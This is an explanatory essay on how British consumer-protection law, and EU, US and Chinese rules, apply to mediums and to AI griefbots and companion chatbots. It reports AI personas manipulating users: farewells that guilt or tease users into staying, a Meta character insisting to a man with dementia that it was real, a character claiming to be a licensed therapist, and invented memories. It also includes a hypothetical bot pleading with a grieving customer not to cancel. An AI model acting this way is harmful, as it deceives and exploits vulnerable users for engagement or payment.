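The British Humanist Association (2008), a charity for non-religious people, welcomed the repeal of the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951. Its chief executive, Hanne Stinson, said the handful of convictions under the Act showed it was not fit for purpose. The government had already presented the change as an answer to people who wanted more prosecutions. In its reply to a petition on the Downing Street website, reproduced in the blog post *Mediums and Psychics beware!* (2007), the government referred them to the coming rules against misleading consumers.

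In April 2008 fortune-tellers, mediums and healers marched to Downing Street with a petition of 5,000 names. They feared that sceptics would bring malicious cases forcing them to prove in court that they could heal people or talk to the dead, according to *Psychics see big trouble over new laws* (2008), a Reuters report in the Mail & Guardian. "No other religion has to do that," said Carole McEntee-Taylor, a healer and co-founder of the Spiritual Workers' Association.

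The fear had some basis, since cases would no longer need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. McEntee-Taylor also objected that the country was losing its legal recognition of genuine mediumship, though she did not oppose the new rules themselves. She explained this to the journalist Archie Bland in *Spirited away*, a feature that The Independent published the day before the repeal. The much older Spiritualists' National Union supported the change. Its president blamed complaints on outsiders who falsely claimed to be mediums, much as Thomas Brooks had in 1950.

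Stinson's charity and McEntee-Taylor agreed at least that mediums would now have to prove they were honest. The Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, took a similar position in its guidance *Spiritual and psychic services*, which made marketers responsible for proving that they had not misled or coerced anyone.

The law only partly shifts the burden of proof to the trader. In civil proceedings, the directive lets a court demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader has none. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor still has to prove that the trader did something the law prohibits, and the trader bears the burden only when relying on a defence, such as having taken proper care.

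### How the test works

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the 2024 Act alongside local trading standards officers, explains the test in *Unfair commercial practices* (2025).

The seller must be a trader, meaning someone acting for business purposes. The CMA interprets this broadly. A charity can be a trader when it asks for donations, and so can a business that collects personal data instead of money. A Spiritualist church that charges at the door is therefore probably a trader, as is the owner of a free companion chatbot that collects what its users tell it. George Deer asked about a medium who gave gloomy warnings and then sold pills in the next room. The rules would apply to both the séance and the pill sales, because the séance promoted the pills.

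The trader must have acted, or failed to act, in connection with promoting or supplying a product. This includes advertising, the service itself and the handling of cancellations. Each act counts separately, so in principle one message from a chatbot could be enough.

That conduct must also be of a prohibited kind. A trader can mislead customers by making a false statement, by presenting true statements in a way that is likely to deceive, or by leaving out or burying something they need to know. Aggressive conduct is also prohibited, whether through harassment, coercion or undue influence. In this Act, undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer, so that she is much less able to make an informed decision. It is separate from the rule that returned Mrs Lyon's fortune, and a regulator can use it even when nobody has asked for money back. Every trader must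 also show the skill and care that customers could expect from an honest business in the same field.

The authority must then decide whether the conduct is likely to make the average consumer take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, so the case does not require a survey or an actual victim. Her decision does not have to be a purchase. Clicking on a link, visiting a shop and giving up on a cancellation all count.

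The authority can skip this stage for 32 practices that the Act bans outright. These include falsely claiming that an offer is about to end and claiming that a product can help people win games of chance, which would cover a psychic who sells lottery numbers. The ban on false medical claims matters most for AI personas. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the 2024 Act widened it from claims to cure an illness to claims to prevent or treat one, and expressly included conditions of the mind. A company that falsely advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore breaks the law regardless of how the claim would affect the average consumer. If the company has good evidence that the treatment works, this ban does not stop it from advertising, but the Illinois law would.

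Prosecutors do not have to prove intent for any of these offences except breach of the general duty of skill and care. Under the consumer rules, William Roy and a sincere but mistaken medium could therefore be guilty of the same offence, though a judge would presumably sentence them differently.

As under the American state laws on chatbot therapists, the authority need not find out whether an engineer wrote a persona's lie or the model learned it in training. The company can defend itself against a criminal charge by proving that it took proper precautions. The argument is then about how well it tested and monitored its product.

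### Credulity and bereavement

A fraudster could exploit a test based on a careful, well-informed person by targeting people who are neither. Under the Act, if a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee that a group is particularly vulnerable to a practice, the authority therefore considers how an average member of that group would react.

The 2005 directive listed three sources of vulnerability: mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity. The 2024 Act lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in", and makes clear that the list is not complete. The CMA's examples of such circumstances are mourning, divorce and losing a job.

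Grief could already matter under the directive, which told authorities to consider whether a trader had exploited a serious misfortune, but only when they were deciding whether he had behaved aggressively, and only if he knew of the misfortune. Under the 2024 Act, grief can also affect the assessment of a misleading advertisement, and it is enough that the trader should have foreseen the problem. The provision protects people like the families Gordon Lang described to MPs in 1950, who had no grave to visit.

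Credulity is a more awkward category because the law can protect Spiritualists from dishonest mediums only by treating their religion as a kind of weakness, an insult Lord Dowding might have resented. The CMA calls the term neutral and applies it to anyone whose beliefs make them readier to accept certain claims, such as people who care about the environment and are therefore more easily misled by false green advertising. Spiritualists fit this description at least as well. The category does have the benefit of stopping a seller from arguing that only a fool would have believed him.

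The provision is limited because it protects the average member of a group, and the average mourner knows the service is software. To protect the 76-year-old man with dementia who thought a chatbot was a real woman, the authority would have to define a narrower group of people with cognitive impairment and show that the company should have expected such people to use its product. That seems easy to show for a companion chatbot with millions of users and much harder for a specialist service with a few hundred.

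The test also leaves open the old problem of how to decide whether a medium's claim is false. If a medium falsely advertises that she will pass on messages from a customer's dead husband, an average widow would surely decide differently if she knew. But after *Ballard*, an American jury could not decide whether a religious claim was false. A British authority can avoid the question by asking the medium for evidence and treating the claim as false when she has none. If officials did this consistently, which nobody seems to have tried, nearly every professional séance in Britain would be unlawful, including those the Spiritualists' union considers respectable. The ASA's advice on lucky charms offers one alternative, which is to accept some unproven beliefs so long as the seller presents them as opinion.

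### Penalties

A person convicted in the Crown Court faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both, the same maximum sentence as under the 1951 Act. A company's officers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. Prosecutors must start proceedings within three years of the offence, or within a year of discovering it if that is earlier.

The larger change is that the CMA can now decide for itself, without going to court, that a business has broken the rules, and can fine it up to £300,000 or 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before 2025 the CMA had to take a trader to court, and neither it nor the court could impose a financial penalty for this kind of civil breach, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The CMA can also act against a foreign company that directs its business at British consumers,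 which matters because most of the large AI persona services are American.

The maximum fine for a business with a turnover below £3 million is £300,000. A medium who earns £20,000 a year could in theory be fined fifteen times that, though a regulator would be unlikely to impose that much. Under rules from 2014, a consumer who bought something because of a misleading statement or aggressive selling can often undo the contract within 90 days and get a refund. These rights remain until ministers replace them.

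### Enforcement against mediums since 2008

There seems to be no reported prosecution of a medium for an ordinary séance under the 2008 Regulations or the 2024 Act. In the nearest case, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor as national consumer regulator, pursued Sky Connection BV, which sent out psychic mailings and referred to an "Institute of Wellbeing". The company could produce no evidence that the institute existed or that its other claims were true. The company, its British parent and their shared director formally promised to stop, and the OFT wrote to the customers.

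The evidence rule worked well in the Sky Connection case because the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) did not have to discuss spirits. It asked for proof that an institute existed, and there was none. But Sky Connection faced only the threat of a court order if it broke its promise.

Psychics continued to sell readings much as before. *Psychic TV* (2010) describes a television channel on which viewers paid £1.50 a minute to consult psychics who said they could talk to the dead and to animals. One told the audience that her job was "to prove to you beyond all doubt" that it was real. Prospect's *We've banned cancer cures from being marketed to vulnerable people* (2017) found psychics charging £60 to £100 or more for a private reading. One customer went after her third miscarriage. The psychic told her the three babies played together and hid things around the house, then hinted that her husband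 was unfaithful. The customer said it had broken her heart all over again.

Bland's account of a séance in about 2007 helps to explain why customers like her seldom complain to a regulator. Two women, one of whom had lost her father and the other her boyfriend, paid £30 each to see the physical medium Warren Caylor. The audience of 80 would have brought in £2,400. Assistants strapped Caylor to a chair and put out the lights. Then a passing car lit the room, and the women saw him on his feet, waving what looked like glowsticks. They considered going to the police but decided it wasn't worth it. Both still believed that contact with the dead was possible. Bland hoped the OFT would at least collect such complaints and notice when several concerned the same person, but it could do so only if people complained.

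The authorities also had less capacity. In 2016 the National Audit Office reported that the number of local trading standards staff had fallen by 56 per cent in seven years. Officers who had to choose would reasonably put unsafe electrical goods ahead of complaints about séances. Many psychics also advertise their readings as entertainment, which makes a case look harder even where the label has little legal effect.

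Prosecutors continued to use ordinary fraud and deception offences when the sums were large. In 2014 a London court sent Juliette D'Souza to prison for ten years. She had posed as a shaman and taken nearly £1 million from people who were ill or desperate. Like Botham, she had lied about where the money went, telling her victims that it would hang as a sacrifice from a tree in the Amazon rainforest.

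*From beyond the grave*, a law article on mediumship written after the repeal, predicted that the new regime would work no better than the old ones, and by number of cases it has arguably done worse. Bland counted 19 guilty verdicts in the 57 years of the 1951 Act. That total may include other offences, because one of his examples is a clairvoyant sentenced in 1988, a year for which the Home Office recorded no prosecution under the Act. Even so, the old law produced some convictions. The lesson for AI services is that removing the need to prove intent doesn't produce enforcement if customers lose small sums and don't complain. A company's saved conversations could make up for some of the missing complaints, but only if a regulator requests them.

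### "Speak to your mother again"

Suppose a company sells a griefbot for £12 a month with the slogan "Speak to your mother again". In smaller text below, the company explains that customers upload old messages to create an AI version of her, which "remembers everything she told you". The company's worldwide sales are £40 million a year.

The provider of an AI impersonation service is a trader, and would be one even if the service were free and it only collected data. Its advertising is a commercial practice because it promotes a product to consumers.

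The slogan is literally false, but this is probably not the company's main problem. Even in protecting vulnerable groups, the directive allows exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, and a British court would probably allow it too. Customers can read what the product is in the text underneath. If the company removed that text, or put it on another page behind a faint link, the slogan alone could deceive them.

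The claim about memory is more dangerous. A griefbot can invent a memory, like the one about the scarf. The company would need evidence that its bot remembers everything, which cannot exist because nobody has a record of everything she said. The company has also failed to mention that the bot may invent things.

The company sells only to people who have lost a mother, so the average consumer here is bereaved, and the company can hardly claim that it didn't foresee their grief. The authority would not assume that these customers mistake the bot for a ghost, since the little research on griefbot users suggests that they don't.

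The next issue is whether an average mourner would decide differently if she knew that the bot might make up memories. Someone about to pay every month for her mother's memories would probably want to know, and might not click on the advertisement if she did. The company could reasonably reply that mourners in the 2026 experiment by Manning and colleagues cared more about a bot's manner than its accuracy, but those people were trying a free research tool for twenty minutes. The CMA would have a good case, though not a certain one.

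Nobody has to prove that the marketing team knew the claim was false. If the authority brought criminal charges, the company could try to show that it had taken all reasonable precautions, which would be difficult if it had never tested the bot's accuracy.

The CMA could fine the company at most 10 per cent of £40 million, or £4 million. If its sales were £2 million, the limit would be £300,000. A company that corrected its advertisement quickly would expect to pay far less, or nothing.

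The case is much stronger if a customer tries to cancel after six months and the bot writes, "Please don't leave me, love. I couldn't bear it twice." The law protects a customer's decision about whether to keep a subscription, and the message puts pressure on her through her grief. The CMA's example of exploiting vulnerability is a funeral director who tells a bereaved relative that a cheap coffin would shame the family. The bot's message is arguably worse, because it comes in the voice of the person who died.

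The company may reply that nobody wrote those words. That would have been a serious defence in Joan's fraud case, but it matters much less here, because the company supplied the message as part of its service and left the persona running during a cancellation.

### Chatbots that argue with a goodbye

The invented message resembles messages companion chatbots have written. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues had a language model play the user in short conversations with six popular apps and say goodbye 200 times on each.

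Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37 per cent of their replies. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at a secret or a photograph she would miss, ignored what she had said, or described grabbing her arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5 per cent and Replika at 31 per cent. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, never did this.

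The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. American adults chatted with an AI companion, said goodbye, and received either a neutral or a manipulative farewell. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times, though from a low base, since most people do very little after a polite farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, rather than enjoyment, but a company that looked only at its usage figures would count it as success.

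In a final experiment, people judged needy or coercive replies harshly and said such replies would make them more likely to abandon the app. They minded the teasing hints less. Competition between apps may therefore eliminate the pleading characters and leave the subtler ones, which work at least as well.

The study is limited because its participants were adults who had no long relationship with the character and had not paid for it. In 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues looked at longer relationships by analysing 582 posts by Replika users. Some described feeling that they had to look after the chatbot's needs, which suggests that pressure could grow with attachment. But people who post about their chatbot are not typical users, so the analysis doesn't show how common the feeling is.

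Under the British test, the hardest question is whether these goodbyes involve a transactional decision. A person who stays for ten more messages has not bought anything or renewed a contract. If the app sells extra messages or shows advertisements, the CMA could argue that staying is a step towards a transaction, much like entering a shop. That argument is weaker for a flat subscription, and the duty of professional care doesn't solve the problem because it also requires a changed decision. The test is easier to meet when the app uses the same words on a user who is trying to cancel.

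The Flourish result also helps regulators because a company cannot easily claim that pleading is an unavoidable side effect of conversational software if another company sells a companion that doesn't plead when users leave.

### Action against AI persona companies

In November 2025 the CMA opened its first investigations under the new fining power, mainly over hidden fees and pressure selling. The eight businesses included ticket sites, driving schools, a gym chain and sellers of furniture and electrical goods, and none was an AI persona company. The choice makes sense for a regulator that wants clear early wins, but it means the British rules on vulnerability did not get an early test against a griefbot or an AI companion.

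The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a longer record in this area, including cases against telephone psychics. It can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without proving intent. In 2014 it brought a case against JDI Dating, an English company. New members of its dating sites received messages that seemed to come from interested local people, and had to pay to reply. The FTC said the company had invented these people, and JDI paid $616,165 to settle. This was concealed imitation for money, using software far simpler than a language model.

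The FTC has also challenged claims made for an expert persona. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never checked whether the software did as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to tell past subscribers about the limits of its service. The FTC did not need evidence that anyone at the company thought the software was useless. The company's failure to check was enough, which is close to the reasoning used against Sky Connection.

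Companion chatbots have been harder to deal with under consumer protection law. In January 2025 three campaign groups complained to the FTC that Replika's advertising and design encouraged emotional dependence. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters and what they do to protect children. The orders were part of a research inquiry, which can lead to cases but doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

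State attorneys general have acted more directly. In August 2025 Ken Paxton of Texas began investigating whether chatbots from Meta and Character.AI misled children into thinking they were mental health services. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had presented a product dangerous to children as harmless entertainment. Because the state itself is the plaintiff, a private settlement with a bereaved parent, like the one in the *Garcia* case, would not end its lawsuit.

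In Europe, the best-known penalty came under data protection law rather than consumer protection law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using the data and no effective way to keep children out. The authority did not have to decide whether Replika had misled or pressured anybody. This made the case simpler, but it also means the decision gives little guidance on how a persona may talk to a lonely customer.

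Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only where the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and bereavement is not among the listed weaknesses. A griefbot that persuades a mourner to keep a £12-a-month subscription for six unwanted months might not be covered. The older consumer directive does not require significant harm, so it is probably more useful for small losses.

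Replika also shows that the choice of remedy matters. Shortly after the Italian order in 2023, the company removed erotic role-play. Users outside Italy complained that their companion had become a stranger, and some described the change as a bereavement. When the authorities shut down a fraudulent medium, customers could go to another, but a griefbot's customer may have months of conversation that no other company holds. An order to stop the bot from pleading during cancellation would protect customers without taking the bot away.

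## Disclaimers, entertainment and notices that the user is talking to a machine

A regulator who does not want to ban a bot can require the company to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Sellers have also issued disclaimers when no law required them, usually to protect themselves. A palmist in Torquay, Devon, was doing this in 1900.

### Mrs Arundel's paper

The Auckland Star's *Palmist Comes to Grief* (1901) reported that a police constable named Muggrage visited Mrs Arundel, who advertised that she told fortunes by reading palms. Before she would look at his hands, she gave him a paper to read and sign. In it she claimed to follow the rules of well-known palmistry textbooks, combined with her own skill, and disavowed all intention to deceive. He paid her a shilling, and she told him that three lines on his hands promised health, wealth and happiness, that he would live to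 eighty, and that he was not fit for hard work.

The local magistrates convicted Mrs Arundel under the Vagrancy Act. She appealed, arguing that nobody had proved she intended to deceive and that no deception had taken place. The constable had testified that he was "deceived all the way through", which is hard to believe because he had presumably gone there to collect evidence. The Lord Chief Justice did not need his testimony, because the only question for him was whether she carried on the business of a professional fortune-teller. The magistrates had found that she did, so he dismissed her appeal on 1 May 1901.

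Ministers described the law differently at the time. In February the Home Secretary, Charles Ritchie, had told MPs that the important point in deciding whether to prosecute palmists was whether they practised "with a view to fraud", according to Hansard (1901). Under that test, a signed disavowal might have helped the defence. Under the court's test it did not, because Mrs Arundel had not denied telling fortunes for money and, if anything, the paper confirmed that she had.

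The paper would have been weak evidence even under a law that required dishonesty, because it described Mrs Arundel's state of mind, which the constable could not check, and a swindler could have printed the same words. The deeds in which Mrs Lyon declared that Daniel Home had not influenced her had the same flaw. A notice about the product helps a customer more, but Mrs Arundel could hardly have stayed in business if she had told her clients that the lines on a hand predict nothing.

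### "Solely for the purpose of entertainment"

The *Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951* gave sellers a reason to describe their services as entertainment, because its offence did not apply "to anything done solely for the purpose of entertainment". According to Hansard, Lord Dowding told the Lords that this would protect performers whose stage shows claimed to be mediumistic, or left open how the tricks were done, provided the shows were purely entertainment. Conjurors and mind-readers therefore did not have to admit to trickery in the middle of the act.

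The exemption depended on what the performer was doing, and the Act did not mention labels. The word "solely" also kept the exemption narrow. A show for people who have bought theatre tickets to be amazed fits easily. A widow who asks in a private sitting whether her husband suffered has not come for amusement, and the medium knows that, whatever the sign on the door says. Theatre mediums who pick bereaved people out of the audience fall somewhere between, since some people have come for a night out and others hope to hear from a dead child. Read strictly, "solely" would exclude such a show, but no court seems to have decided the point.

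New York has a similar exemption in an otherwise much harsher law, which makes it a misdemeanour to tell fortunes for a fee except in a show "solely for the purpose of entertainment or amusement". Storefront psychics therefore have an obvious reason to put "for entertainment only" in the window, but the sign does not make a consultation part of a show.

British psychics still label their services as entertainment, although the consumer rules that replaced the 1951 Act in 2008 contain no exemption for it. A court now asks whether the seller's whole presentation, including any such label, would mislead the average consumer. Under the code that the Advertising Standards Authority applies, a qualification may clarify a claim but must not contradict it. A psychic who advertises guidance from a customer's late mother therefore cannot fix the advertisement by adding a footnote that says the service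 is for entertainment.

Believers also disliked the entertainment label because it meant denying their own beliefs. Carole McEntee-Taylor, the healer who marched to Downing Street in 2008, told reporters that she did not want to stand over somebody she was healing and say that she didn't believe in it. Her objection was reasonable, because the label is untrue when a sincere medium uses it. Fraudulent mediums use it as a precaution, and only a performer who really is putting on a show can use it honestly.

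AI persona services also use disclaimers. Character.AI used to remind users above each chat that everything its characters said was made up, but according to Megan Garcia's complaint, one of them claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. The company later added a stronger warning, with special wording for characters whose names include terms such as "therapist" or "doctor". When a character contradicts the disclaimer, the user has to decide which to believe. Psychologists have tested a very similar conflict with stage magicians.

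### Experiments with magicians and fake mediums

In *Occult belief* (Benassi, Singer and Reynolds, 1980), Craig Reynolds, a student who was good at stage magic, performed for university classes in California. Bearded and wearing a choir robe, he read written messages while blindfolded and stroked a metal bar until it bent. The regular teacher introduced him to some classes as a psychic, to others as possibly a magician, and to the rest as definitely a magician. The students wrote down their reactions, and the researchers sorted the comments by what each student seemed to think Reynolds was.

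*Cherished beliefs*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that in class after class, between 58 and 77 per cent of students were convinced that the performer had psychic powers, even when the teacher had made clear that they would see only stage magic. Later accounts give different figures for the students who had been told this. *Magic Performances* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018) says more than half considered a psychic explanation, while *Conjuring cognition* (Wiseman and Watt, 2020), a review of this research, says about a third decided he was psychic. Even a third is a large share of people who had been told it was stage magic. But nobody had measured the students' beliefs beforehand, and the result depends on how the researchers interpreted a few handwritten lines.

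Psychologists at Goldsmiths, University of London, have since repeated the idea with better measurements. *Priming psychic and conjuring abilities of a magic demonstration influences event interpretation* (Mohr, Koutrakis and Kuhn, 2015) used a candle trick. A volunteer wrote the names of five living people and one dead person on slips of paper, and the magician put a lit candle on each. The volunteer blew out all the candles, and about twenty seconds later the one on the dead person's name relit itself.

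Their lecturer first introduced the performer to all 91 students as a man who had passed most of the laboratory's preliminary tests of psychic ability. Their booklets then told half of them that he was a professional magician and the other half that he was a psychic. Here the notice reduced belief somewhat. On a scale from one to seven, average agreement with a psychic explanation was 2.11 among students told he was a magician and 2.82 among those told he was a psychic. Neither group found the candle very convincing, so there was little belief for the notice to reduce.

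The disclaimer failed when the act was more convincing. Lesaffre and her colleagues ran three more classroom performances, with 261 students in the final analysis. In two of them, the performer claimed to contact a dead relative of a volunteer, who was secretly an accomplice. He got most details right but made a small, plausible mistake, such as calling her father Zack instead of Jack. She became increasingly upset, and he ended by telling her that her father was proud of her. Students who had read that he was a magician explained what they saw in much the same way as students who had read that he was a psychic. Across the three performances, 96 of the 261 students agreed to some extent with both the magician and the psychic explanations.

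The participants were psychology students whose lecturer was known to study magic, so they had more reason than most people to suspect a trick. The researchers also had to drop 47 of the 170 students in the largest group, mostly for not finishing an unrelated number task, and they thought the wording of the two introductions might have been too similar. They suggested that a powerful performance can make an earlier notice redundant. *Fake science* (2018), a companion study with a similar result, replaced the psychic with a supposed psychologist who demonstrated bogus mental techniques. According to Goldsmiths' *Magic makes you believe, even if you know it’s a trick*, it made no difference whether students knew they were watching a magician.

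Feelings may be part of the reason people believe a séance is real. In *Talking to the dead in the classroom* (Lesaffre, Kuhn and colleagues, 2020), 419 Swiss students watched a staged séance with no disclaimer, and 65 per cent reported a genuine paranormal event. Students who described their feelings about it afterwards were more likely to give a paranormal explanation than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the bereaved daughter on stage was acting.

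The most useful result for anyone drafting a notice comes from *Experiencing misinformation* (Kuhn, Ortega and colleagues, 2022). The study divided 225 teenagers visiting the college on an open day into three groups before the fake séance. One group received no warning. Another read that the performer was a professional magician with no psychic ability. The third read this too, along with an explanation of the methods he would use: an accomplice in the audience, general statements that fit everyone, and an electronic die that showed him which colour a volunteer had picked.

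The general warning made students more willing to call the performance a trick, but the points they gave the psychic explanation clearly fell only when they were told the method. With no warning, students' general belief in psychic powers rose by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. With the general warning, it rose by about half as much, just short of statistical significance. It did not rise noticeably among students who knew the method.

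In a second experiment, 125 students learned afterwards how the trick was done, and their belief in psychic powers fell sharply. It was still down a week later among the 78 who answered again. The students were taking a course in which they expected to hear about magic and deception, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

A notice that says "This is AI" resembles the general warning. A notice like the detailed warning would explain that the bot predicts likely sentences from the messages the customer uploaded, and that it can make up a memory that sounds right. No law on AI notices seems to require that much detail.

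### The rules on AI notices in December 2026

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. It has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. An amendment in force from 27 July postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, but did not postpone this disclosure requirement.

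The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people who deal with it directly are clearly told that it is AI, no later than the first interaction. It does not have to repeat the notice. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, lists chatbots, voice assistants, avatars and companion devices among the systems covered, but says simple rule-based replies are not covered. A griefbot plainly is.

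It also does not have to give a notice if it would be obvious in the circumstances, to someone like the average consumer, that the user is talking to a machine. A griefbot company could argue that its customers know what they are talking to because they have just uploaded their mother's text messages, and it would be right about most of them. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them too, but this does not cover people who are vulnerable because of grief. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are meant to help national authorities apply such exceptions consistently. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began, and left formal adoption until the translations were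 ready.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that other software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the law firm COBALT notes that nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. Those who breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

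American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is not required more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots also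 requires disclosure whenever the user asks, a sensible rule that the other two laws do not specify.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. Companies must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, remind them again when they show signs of excessive dependence, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Some provisions go beyond notices. The draft barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives, and the final rules bar companies from offering minors virtual relatives or partners.

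| Law | Who must get a notice | When | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Anyone dealing directly with the system, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | None |
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | Start of the conversation, at most once a day | Every three hours |
| California, adults | Users of a companion that could pass for human | No fixed time | None |
| California, known minors | Every such user | No fixed time for the first notice | Every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
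| China | Every user | During use | On signs of dependence, with a break reminder after two hours |

Britain has no equivalent of Article 50, so omitting a notice is unlawful there only if it misleads consumers or breaks some other rule. In the United States, a requirement to give a short factual notice is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than the bans on chatbot therapists.

The three-hour interval between reminders is odd because someone who talks to a companion bot for forty minutes every night would never reach it, yet could become very attached over a year. A user who does reach it has probably spent the whole evening with the bot, so the reminder comes too late to do what it was meant to do.

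A notice shown only at the start of a chat can also scroll out of view. The 76-year-old man with dementia was misled by a Meta character called Big sis Billie. Reuters found in August 2025 that the conversation opened with a line saying the messages were generated by AI, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The character then repeatedly assured him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died. A rule that a persona must never deny being software would have helped him more than any banner, and it would be easy to test.

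### Labels, persuasion and closeness

Governments presumably require these notices because they hope people will be more careful if they know they are talking to a machine. Recent experiments suggest that this knowledge makes people more careful in some ways but not in others.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos of Stanford University and her colleagues tested whether authorship labels change how persuasive a message is. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The messages moved people's support by nearly ten points on a 100-point scale. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly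 change how far their support moved.

In a 2025 study, Esther Boissin and her colleagues found the same in conversation. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model that argued against it, and their belief fell whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. That is good news when the software argues for the truth, but neither experiment suggests that a label would protect a customer from software that argues for a £40,000 preservation package.

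Labels change how a conversation feels. In a 2026 paper, Tobias Kleinert and his colleagues had 492 people exchange increasingly personal questions and answers by text with a partner, whose answers came from either a language model or real people. On emotional subjects, participants felt closer to the model than to the human when they believed the model was human. When they knew it was AI, they felt less close and put less effort into their own answers, though some closeness still developed.

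Matan Rubin and his colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025 from nine studies with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated the same sympathetic reply as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written it. Some chose to wait days for a human answer rather than get an immediate one from an AI.

These results weaken the case for the laws. An AI label seems to reduce the comfort people get from a conversation without making them less likely to accept what the AI tells them. If so, Joan, the widow with the griefbot of her husband Peter, would get less comfort from the service, and the label would not protect her savings.

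These experiments are only a rough guide to someone like Joan, because the participants had no history with the software, used it for only minutes, and encountered policy arguments rather than a husband's pleas.

### Whether reminders harm lonely users

Linnea Laestadius, who had earlier studied the posts of Replika users, and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that repeated reminders could make matters worse. People who seek out a companion chatbot generally know what it is and can become attached anyway, so telling them again is unlikely to loosen the attachment. It could even encourage people to confide more, because some prefer a listener that cannot judge them. A person who feels that nobody else supports her may also feel lonelier each time she is reminded that her only confidant is not a person.

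Their premise is well supported. The Replika users who grieved in 2023 and the people in Manning and colleagues' experiment who wrote to "grandma" all knew they were using software. The evidence of harm is weaker and consists mostly of inference from studies of loneliness and attachment. There seems to be no published trial that gave some long-term companion users the three-hourly reminders and others none.

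Supporters of reminders can reply that the interruption is useful even if the information isn't. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 adults, published in 2025, people who used a chatbot more each day also reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The trial did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the loneliness may have come first. Still, the finding is a reason to prompt someone to stop for the night.

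This reply supports a reminder to take a break better than it supports a reminder that the companion is not human, and New York requires only the second. A company could suggest a rest, or ask whether the user has talked to a friend that day, without telling her something she already knows. A stronger reason to repeat that the companion is not human is that some users don't know it, or once knew it and have lost hold of it. Those users are probably few but have the most to lose. China's approach of reminding people who show signs of dependence tries to find the users at risk, but it requires the company to watch for those signs. Attachment and confusion are also different problems, so a lonely user who knows she is talking to a machine would get the reminder, while a confused one who chats for ten minutes a day might not.

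### What a notice can do

When a service openly imitates someone, the customer already knows it is a machine, so a notice saying so adds almost nothing. A more specific notice might help. A griefbot company has the messages its customer uploaded, so it could check the bot's claimed memories against them and mark any it cannot trace. The woman whose bot described a scarf would then have known that the story did not come from her grandmother's messages. She might still have wondered whether it was true, but she would have had a reason to doubt it. These marks would not prevent customers from becoming dependent on the bot, and a company that pressures customers to keep paying would still need to stop.

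Notices can do the most against concealed imitation, because they correct the customer's exact mistake. JDI Dating could not have charged people to reply to its invented admirers if each message had been honestly labelled. But a notice has to address what the user actually gets wrong. A user may know that a "therapist" is software and still believe that it has a licence or that doctors have tested it, and "you are talking to AI" does not correct that belief. The notice also won't help someone with dementia who cannot remember it. For such users, the law has to control what the persona may claim.

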